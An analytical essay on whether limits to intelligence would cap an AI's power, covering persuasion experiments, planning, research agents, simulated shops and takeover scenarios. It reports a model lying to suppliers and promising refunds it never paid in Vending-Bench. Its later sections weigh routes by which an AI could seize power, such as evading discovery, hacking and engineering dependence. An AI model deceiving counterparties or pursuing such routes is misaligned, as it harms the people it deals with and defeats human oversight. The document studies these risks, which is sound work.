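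In AISI's fourth experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the same people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

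*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts their predictions about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. At least for persuasion by text, this is a fair judgment of their general claim that human performance is close to the limit. It is premature for their specific prediction, which is about serious sacrifices, not gifts of up to £1. A direct test of that prediction is unlikely, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in persuading people to give up their savings.

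Fraud provides some evidence instead, since fraudsters regularly get people to make ruinous payments. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. The employee was wrong about who was asking and didn't knowingly act against anyone's interests. According to Mercier, people's defences depend heavily on judging whom to trust. An AI can fake many of the signs they rely on. A persuader who is willing to deceive can therefore get some people to do things that cause serious harm. How far a superintelligence could outdo a professional fraudster is unknown.

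### Winning over an institution

None of these experiments measured persuasion of a government, a company or an army. Results for individuals may not carry over to such groups, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a persuader needs a majority of a seven-member board and has the same chance of convincing each member, independently of the others. If that chance is 30%, the persuader wins a majority only 13% of the time. This rises to 50% of the time if the chance is 50%, and 71% if it is 60%. Doubling the chance of convincing each member, from 30% to 60%, therefore makes winning a majority more than five times as likely.

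Real board members influence one another, and their discussions can spread a good argument or expose a bad one. Institutions also ask for documents, consult people with opposing interests and often take months to decide. Delay works against a persuader who gets only one conversation, because most of the effect will have faded by the time of the vote. An AI adviser that staff consult every day would be in a far stronger position, because it could renew the effect and help prepare the documents.

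### Close contests

Small shifts in opinion can decide a close election. Joe Biden won the American presidency in 2020 by a combined margin of about 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. They also found that similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points.

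The difficulty is getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would gain an estimated 57,000 votes. Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin have about 7% of the country's adults, so they would account for roughly 4,000 of those votes, a tenth of Biden's combined margin there. The estimate treats a change of mind about a policy as a vote, but Kalla and Broockman found that votes for candidates were much harder to shift.

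Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. They assumed that chatbots would be as effective in real life as in their experiment, but that advertisements would be only 1% as effective, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. With the experts' median figure of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

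Attention may not stay this scarce. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to get people talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best AI, its developers might still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

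Rival persuaders are a further obstacle. None of the AI experiments had two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person, so we can only guess how far they would cancel each other out. In experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), people who heard opposing arguments still tended to move towards the stronger one, and repeating a weak argument did little to help it. Most of the advantage should disappear if both sides have equally good AI. If only one side has it, the AISI results suggest a lead of four to six points over skilled humans straight after a conversation, and much less a few months later.

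Rival campaigns are most likely to cancel each other out in a national election, where both parties are rich and voters already know them. This is less likely in a party primary, a local referendum or a shareholder vote, where people have fewer fixed opinions and may hear from only one side. Someone who secretly tries to influence a decision may face no rival, because the other side does not know there is anything to answer.

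## Research, business and long-term strategy

Someone who runs a company or a research programme may wait years for results, and the goal may have changed by then. A persuader, by comparison, often learns within minutes whether an argument has worked. Most plans for gaining power would involve some work with slow feedback, such as building up businesses or developing new technology.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI's advantage will be greatest in short tasks with checkable results, and much smaller, if any, in long-term strategy. They accept that AI may one day far outperform today's humans in many fields. Their examples of short-term goals include winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given amount of traffic, and picking shares to hold for a week. Long-term goals include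 raising a company's value over a decade or a country's GDP over a generation. Nobody can confidently judge a strategy for these goals until it has been carried out.

### AI engineers and AI chief executives

People resisting a hostile AI would have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman therefore compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with humans who use AI systems that have only short-term goals. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm that consists entirely of AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if the all-AI firm were so much stronger that anyone who refused to put AI in charge fell badly behind.

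An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this should win market share. A human can follow the reasoning and later check the market share. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it found good plans that nobody could check in this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by a huge tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think such plans rarely work outside games, because beyond some point in the future even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect intelligence to help most at medium range, where the answer isn't obvious but can still be predicted.

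They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and learns from rewards, which may come only at the end. If each step carries a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, the system completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks, which leaves almost no successes to learn from on the longer tasks. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move.

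This makes an AI harder to train, but it doesn't limit how well a trained one could plan. Developers can also reward partial progress. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That was fair in 2022, but AI companies now routinely use the method to train language models to reason and write software.

### The test scores of leaders

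Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used to compare men in different occupations. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation is the typical distance of a man's score from the average.

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
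| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would be people who score in the top 0.1% for it. Instead, large companies choose people who score lower than doctors and pay them three times what doctors earn. Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that companies would pay so much and still systematically pick the wrong people.

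Several readers replied in the online discussion of the essay that leaders need many qualities, so a group chosen for all of them will not be exceptional in any one. Some arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose companies could identify the best 0.1% of leaders, who would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. If leadership had a correlation of 0.25 with test scores, these people would average 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the test, the same as the heads of large Swedish companies. In this example, each extra point of intelligence improves leadership by the same amount, so an average this low can occur without diminishing returns.

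In the table, the heads of larger companies have higher scores. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer also used Swedish military data, and found in 2018 that chief executives' cognitive ability rises with company size, though the relationship is not very strong. Higher ability seems to keep bringing a modest benefit, although large companies may simply care more about impressive candidates.

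The Swedish scores also cover a narrow range, so they are not evidence of what would happen far beyond it. Barak conceded that something new might happen at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but said, correctly, that there was no evidence for this.

### Does the argument prove too much?

One critic objected that the argument implies people do not differ in any way that matters in their ability to plan for the long term. Another asked whether it meant that business acumen and military genius do not exist. Barak answered that leaders do have talent but that it depends on the situation, citing Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple and failed at his other computer company, NeXT. The critic replied that the same could be said of mathematicians, who may prove a brilliant theorem and then make no progress on a different problem.

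The evidence on how much executives affect company results is mixed. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved between large American companies and reported in 2003 that some were associated with better results wherever they went. In 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce questioned how much of this pattern the managers had caused.

Barak and Edelman could instead claim that leaders do differ, but that the best are already close to the limit. This is more plausible, but the Swedish scores would no longer support it, because they only compare people with one another.

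Critics also objected to the comparison with chaotic systems, because weather varies within a fixed range and returns to its averages, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries. Barak replied that a simple rule can predict the steady part of such a trend and that the rest is noise, so complicated strategies gain nothing. This is a good reply about forecasting, but a planner can also change what happens. For example, a founder can build a company that takes a larger share of the economy without predicting what the economy will look like in ten years.

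The same critic saw no reason to think that evolution had brought human planning anywhere near its limit. Superforecasters did much better than other volunteers who could read the same news, which gives some support to this view. Leaders are probably at least as far from the best possible performance as forecasters are, because they get less feedback on their strategies than forecasters get on their forecasts.

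Another reader proposed what seems the most sensible compromise. As the horizon lengthens, the best possible performance gets worse, but reaching it may take more and more skill. Two planners of different ability would then do about equally well on very short tasks, which both find easy, and on very long ones, where neither can achieve much. The more able planner's lead would be largest in between. This fits Barak and Edelman's picture, but it leaves open the horizon at which the lead is largest, which for a superintelligence might be a decade.

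Barak and Edelman's comparison between the two firms also assumes that humans would have AI tools they could rely on. One critic argued that even a short-term goal such as "prevent hacking" is hard to specify. Barak thought hacking was a bad example for the critic to use, because experts can demonstrate and classify security flaws. The critic partly agreed, but asked how anyone would verify that defences against a biological attack were foolproof. Barak and Edelman also doubted that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive. The critic suggested that the AI could work through a human figurehead, and that money and status would attract plenty of volunteers for the role.

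### Two open-ended research projects

Barak and Edelman count scientific papers among the short-term products, because readers can judge a finished paper on its merits. A reader of the essay objected that science also needs long-term plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

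AI has progressed very quickly on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that it could no longer measure progress.

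In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research questions with no fixed method or measure of success. They took the main questions from two papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

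The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in the OpenClaw software, had six days for each of two questions, with $3,000 to spend on its own thinking and more for experiments. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on, for a type of model that works with tables.

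The AI did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix. It repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

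The authors found the agent's first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agent abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the personas question, it had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. On the other question, it gave up six approaches in 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half the thinking budget unused.

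The agent's AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human graders found, and its own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it should have started again. It gave serious criticisms no more weight than minor ones. This resembles the frame problem, since the agent had the relevant facts but did not pick them out.

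Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that could answer half of all such questions well enough would still fail on both of two questions a quarter of the time, and one with a 77% success rate would do so about one time in 20. The details of the failures are more informative than the count, because the papers were a long way from acceptance and went wrong in similar ways. When the researchers repeated the second project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, most of the same faults appeared. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw was to blame, but the sample is still only two questions.

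The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted that AI would have little room to outdo people, were on the core team. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They released the graders' reviews so that others could check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two projects because the original paper was not yet public. They also required the agent to produce a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result when it had nothing better.

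The results can't show that AI had reached a ceiling. The human authors made progress on the same questions, so better answers were possible. But they took months and used far more computing power, and nobody tested what a human researcher could do in six days. The experiments gave results within hours, so the failures can't be due to the unpredictability of the distant future. Hasty choices and poor use of feedback seem a much better explanation.

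### Shops run by AI

Running a small business takes many simple decisions that must stay consistent over months. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But even the best models sometimes misread a delivery date or a charge and never recovered. In one run, the model treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

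The second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with $574 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, with $5,478. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, partly by lying to suppliers and promising refunds that it never paid. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. This suggests that models could still improve a great deal, although the estimate is neither a measured human score nor a strict ceiling.

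Real customers were more difficult. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked. It also did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15.

Newer Claude models ran the shop later that year, with better tools and stricter procedures, and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped a lot, especially a rule requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Employees could still talk the agent into foolish plans. For example, it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a future date for a fixed price, which American law has banned since 1958.

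An ordinary shopkeeper would have avoided most of these mistakes, so they are not evidence of a limit on intelligence. The improvement in procedures also shows that an agent can do better at long tasks without a better model, because a checklist can replace some of the judgement the agent lacks.

### More code, few more releases

Software development shows a gap between activity and results on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

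Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the previous time, so the same team can make 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only 56% more, unless AI also helped with design, testing and review. The figures are therefore what one would expect if AI had greatly sped up one part of the work. This is only an illustration, because some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed.

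More capable AI could take over much of the remaining work, so the gap in releases probably does not reflect a lasting limit. Downloads are different because people have limited time to try new software. If all developers release more programs, each program may get fewer users. This would limit developers as a group, but one developer with much better AI than the rest could still take users from them.

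### What the next models should show

People do better than AI agents at research and shopkeeping, so the agents' failures there reflect a present lack of skill. Barak and Edelman could still be right about what will happen once AI catches up. If they are, agents will learn to explore more patiently and write papers as good as the human ones, but further gains in intelligence will then bring smaller and smaller improvements, especially in long projects. If people are instead well below the best possible performance, researchers with unpublished papers should start to find that an agent has answered their question better than they did. Future tests would need to hide which paper was the agent's, or the researchers' pride might affect the grades.

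Alternatively, AI might improve slowly at open-ended work because success is hard to check. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems with known answers, but judging a research paper takes an expert days. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might solve this problem, because they reliably rejected the agent's drafts. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected good ones too. The agent's own reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

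So far, the gap has narrowed fastest where a computer can check the result. FrontierMath's hardest level went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months, while the best Vending-Bench score rose steeply between models but remained far below Andon Labs' estimate. The evidence of improvement in research is weaker. Opus 4.8 wrote better papers with extended reasoning than in trial runs without it, but it made the same basic mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol used real data where Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for the best idea it had found. These two models came out close together, so comparing them reveals little about progress over time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

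Strategy over several years will be much harder to test. Suppose AI leadership raised a company's chance of success over five years from 50% to 60%, a valuable advantage. Researchers would need nearly 400 companies led by AI and as many led by people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI would find it just as hard to learn from such results, unless it could use simulations or early signs of success instead. But human leaders have always had to learn from a handful of companies or wars that they couldn't replay, so their strategies may well be far from the best.

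## Whether limited gains can still add up to great power

An agent's power need not be proportional to its skill at each task. If the sceptics are right that even a superintelligence could forecast, trade, persuade and plan only slightly better than the best people, they still need a separate argument for their conclusion that it would gain only slightly more power.

### Narrow leads and repeated contests

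In many competitions the winner takes the whole prize, however small the lead. Gwern's examples are a horse that wins by a fraction of a second and a shipping company that plans its routes slightly better than its rivals. If the company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit, cutting its costs by 1.5% of revenue raises its profit by half.

Repetition makes a small advantage more reliable. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Gwern makes the same point about the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating implied a score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

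Advantages can also multiply. A scientist's output may be the product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone who is 20% better on each of five such factors would then produce about 2.5 times as much (1.2⁵).

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that chess players start with equal forces, while an AI that wanted to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Skill can make up for some of that disadvantage. The best chess programs beat top players after giving up a couple of pawns, but they would lose a slow game to a grandmaster if they started without a queen.

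A gambling game shows how much the starting position matters. Two players bet one chip at a time until one holds all 100. The table gives the chance that the more skilful player wins.

| Skilful player's chips at the start | If they win 52% of bets | If they win 60% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 55% | 98% |
| 1 | 8% | 33% |

A skilful player with a small edge and a single chip usually goes broke before the edge has time to matter. Smaller bets would solve this problem. If the player could cut the chip into a hundred pieces and bet them one at a time, even a player who wins 52% of bets would win everything more than 99.9% of the time, after roughly 250,000 bets.

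An agent that starts with little and has only a slight edge therefore needs many small contests, none of which can ruin it. It also needs opponents who keep playing without learning from their losses, but investors, at least, copy strategies that work. An AI that people were trying to catch would be worse off still. If each of its moves carried a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery ended the attempt, it would more likely than not be caught within 69 moves. Compounding small gains seems to help a rich company or a government with slightly better AI than its rivals much more than it helps an AI acting alone.

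Intelligence might compound if each AI helped to design a better one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of such explosive growth lack support, partly because good ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He also warns against extending growth curves into the future. A curve that researchers fitted to world population in 1960 reached infinity in 2026.

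Thorstad's account of computer chips gives some support to both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. But the number of transistors on the best chips still rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, because the industry kept spending more on research. AI developers could similarly make up for harder problems by running more AI researchers, until they ran short of chips, energy or money. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An AI that stopped far short of that could still have a large enough lead to build on.

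### Speed and numbers

An AI that made no better decisions than a capable person could still be formidable if it thought much faster or ran as millions of copies. Sotala describes three kinds of superintelligence distinguished by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: *speed*, which thinks faster than people; *collective*, which combines many smaller minds; and *quality*, which is vastly smarter than people. A low limit on how good individual decisions can be mainly reduces the benefits of quality superintelligence.

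The number of copies could be very large. Training a language model takes roughly three times as much computation per word as running it. The computing power used to train a model on 10 trillion words, about the amount used to train large 2024 models, could therefore generate 30 trillion words. A person who thought aloud at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 1.7 million years to produce that many. If the model thought as well as a person, its developer could have the equivalent of 1.7 million workers for a year. The true number might be much smaller, because a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same answer.

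Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses such numbers to argue that AI could defeat humanity even if it were "merely human-level". It compares the AIs to a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the hard part is usually getting computers to do something at all, and that doing it quickly and in large quantities soon follows.

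A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post, who also believes that chaos limits prediction, imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It would not be omniscient, but it could do far more than humanity. However, much of its power in this example comes from the robots, which somebody would have to build.

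Even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments and other physical processes, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they argue that intelligent workers look for the slowest step and improve it. The Human Genome Project was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after their methods and equipment had improved. This is good evidence that people can shorten a long technical project, though this one still took 13 years.

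Adding more workers also creates problems. Ten workers form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand form 499,500. Copies of an AI would have some advantages over human colleagues, since they would start with the same knowledge and could pass on everything they learned. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in each copy's error is common to all of them, averaging a million copies' estimates reduces the typical error by only 29%.

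Many weaker minds don't automatically add up to a strong one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. Adding more minds helps most with work that divides into separate parts, such as checking millions of lines of software or holding thousands of conversations, and least with a single difficult judgement, such as whether to start a war. If there is little room to improve on human strategy, running millions of copies of an AI won't change that, but the copies could carry out an ordinary strategy extremely well.

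### Control without prediction

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* assumes that the main function of cognition is to predict the future and plan based on those predictions. Several of Heninger and Johnson's commenters disputed this. One wrote that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by "developing ways of handling whatever weather happens".

A thermostat is the simplest example. It can't forecast a cold night or an open window, but it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. Suppose random disturbances push some quantity up or down by about one unit every minute. After 10,000 minutes, or about a week, it will typically have drifted 100 units from its starting point. A controller that can't predict the disturbances, but removes half of the deviation every minute, will typically keep the quantity within about 1.2 units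 of its starting point.

This can work in chaotic systems too. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of the tokamak, a fusion machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if automatic controllers didn't keep adjusting the magnets. These controllers are very fast but not very smart. They don't need to predict what the gas would do a minute later, because they adjust the magnets long before then.

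Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, since a small push eventually has a large effect. In the 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel. But its engineers could calculate what each push would do. Another of Heninger and Johnson's commenters objected that an agent can control a system only as far as it can predict it. An agent couldn't use small interventions to steer the economy, for example, without knowing which way they would push it.

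The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Gwern approvingly quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of this idea. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, and Dyson thought he was wrong about it because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. Nobody has learned to control the weather since. The atmosphere is vast, and people have no way to confine it as a tokamak's magnets confine plasma.

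An agent can also reduce its need for accurate predictions by choosing plans that work in many possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI unsure which of ten theories was true could build a device that works under any of them. They cite GPS satellites, whose designers allowed for clocks both with and without Einstein's correction in case his theory was wrong.

All of these methods require resources. Even a good thermostat can't keep a house warm if the boiler is too small. A device that works under ten theories usually costs more than one that works under a single theory. A central bank can respond to a recession it failed to predict by cutting interest rates, but an AI with no money or authority can't respond that way.

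Other people's reactions are a further difficulty. One commenter pointed out that rivals who can check and correct a system more often than an intruder may need much less intelligence to undo the intruder's work. Control also lapses when contact stops. Someone in the same thread suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening to influence a person, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. AI's effect on opinions fades quickly, which gives this some support.

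The ability to control events without predicting them is therefore more useful for keeping power than for gaining it. This is less reassuring if people give AI a lot of power in the first place. An AI that already runs a company's supply chain, or advises a minister every day, has a means of influencing events. It can watch the results of its actions and correct them without having seized power.

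### Choosing easier problems

An agent that wants power does not need to do well at every kind of problem. It can avoid problems like forecasting elections and look for a route to power that depends on problems with clear rules and success that can be checked quickly.

Breaking into computer networks is one such problem, because an attempt either gains access or fails, and the attacker can often find out at once and try again. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI's performance on simulated cyberattacks was improving faster than earlier trends had suggested. Success in a simulation does not guarantee success against a well-defended organisation whose staff are looking for intruders. Defenders can also use AI to find the same weaknesses first, and a repaired weakness usually stays repaired. But machines can practise hacking a great deal, and none of the arguments about unpredictable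 societies implies a low limit on how good they could become at it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that biology could become another such field. The reviewer in Understanding AI quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. He finds this guess hard to reconcile with their account of why AI is dangerous. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so nobody can predict exactly what will come out, and they compare this process to evolution. The reviewer replies that if some grown systems are too complex for anyone to predict, living things are surely among them.

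The objection is reasonable but goes a little too far. People don't fully understand neural networks or cells, but that doesn't show that a better thinker couldn't. AlphaFold showed that at least one part of biology was more predictable than most scientists had expected. However, predicting a protein's shape is much easier than predicting how a new organism will behave, and AI-designed drugs still have to go through ordinary trials, so a week seems far too short.

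Someone who completely solves a technical problem may still gain little power. The reviewer points out that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, yet none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman remained in charge, because turning the scientists' ideas into results took uranium plants, radio stations and armies. These scientists weren't trying to seize power, so their example doesn't prove that they couldn't have, but it is hard to see how Fermi's skill at physics could have let him take over the United States.

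Ruling a society for decades is an open-ended problem. An intruder who controlled every computer in a country would still have to keep food supplied and stop people from disconnecting the machines. No quick test shows whether a policy will keep a population obedient for ten years.

However, an AI might not need to rule people, because it could destroy its opponents or make them depend on it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which a superintelligence releases a seemingly mild virus that later causes many cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. Here a technical achievement partly replaces persuasion. But the plan depends on people failing to discover where the disease came from and trusting the AI with the cure, and such reactions are hard to predict.

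### Humans and other animals

Humans can't predict the weather a month ahead and know no efficient method for solving every NP-hard problem, but they have far more power than any other animal. Gwern argues that diminishing returns to brainpower did not prevent humans from gaining this power. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, yet it doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and they have driven many species to extinction and travelled to the Moon.

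Sotala cites Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If every fixed gain in ability required a tenfold increase in brain size, a fourfold increase would have produced only 60% of one gain. So either some gains require a much smaller increase in size, or a modest gain in ability can have enormous consequences. Better brain organisation probably mattered too. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans but much less power, though Gwern suggests that their large bodies use up many of those neurons.

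Another view is that humans became powerful mainly through culture and numbers. Humans have had brains roughly like today's for perhaps 200,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly rare and lived by hunting and gathering. Their power grew as they accumulated tools and knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people survive mainly on knowledge they have learned from others and could not have worked out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well because they knew how to find and prepare the local food.

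Experiments with children and apes fit this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-olds and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause and effect, but the children did far better at learning from other people. The children had not started school, so the results are weak evidence about adult reasoning, but they suggest that learning from others is a large part of what makes humans different.

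If culture and numbers matter most, one brilliant AI on an isolated computer would be more like Burke and Wills, and less dangerous than the comparison with animals suggests. But a real AI would begin with much of humanity's written knowledge, and its copies could share new discoveries far faster than people can teach them to their children. The cultural explanation gives more reason to worry about a large population of AIs. It also suggests they would need factories and laboratories as well as knowledge, since human culture includes a lot of physical equipment.

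The comparison has other weaknesses. No animal designed humans or tried to keep them under control, and a chimpanzee can't read about human plans or ask a second human for advice. Human power over animals also has surprising limits. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and have failed almost everywhere.

People seldom need to predict much to wipe out a species. The first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within about 150 years. They had no theory of ecosystems and presumably no plan to exterminate the moa, but they wanted the meat and were better hunters than any the bird had faced before. A much more capable species can destroy a weaker one as a side effect of pursuing something else, even if neither can predict far ahead.

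### What different catastrophes require

Low ceilings would make some AI catastrophes much less likely and hardly affect others.

| Scenario | What AI has to do | How much low ceilings would help |
|---|---|---|
| One AI quickly seizes power | Defeat all opposition from a small start | A lot, unless technology alone is enough |
| Many AIs seize power together | Match people at most work and cooperate | Somewhat |
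| A small group of people seizes power | Replace the workers and soldiers who might refuse | Very little |
| Someone builds a new weapon | Solve a technical problem | Little, if the problem is well structured |
| People gradually lose control | Do most jobs adequately and cheaply | Very little, except in the top jobs |

The quick takeover requires the most from the AI, which has to acquire money, helpers or weapons before people notice, often in situations it has never practised. If its plan has six steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has only a 26% chance of working. If the AI can make a second, independent attempt at each step that fails, the chance rises to 78%. Low ceilings on the AI's performance make each step less likely to work, and the risk of discovery makes second attempts harder to get.

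Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the AI has to be omniscient. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that many details of the future are hard to foresee, but that it is an "easy call" that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. They also expect the AI to leave its developers few chances to correct a mistake. In response to the suggestion that people could pull the plug, they say on their book's website that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem.

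*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to show that a player can be unbeatable without being all-powerful. The chess program AlphaZero can't win from a hopeless position, yet the writer would bet his life savings on it against all the world's grandmasters, even if they worked together and had a day for each move. Similarly, an AI would not need to make perfect decisions to win if its opponents always made worse ones.

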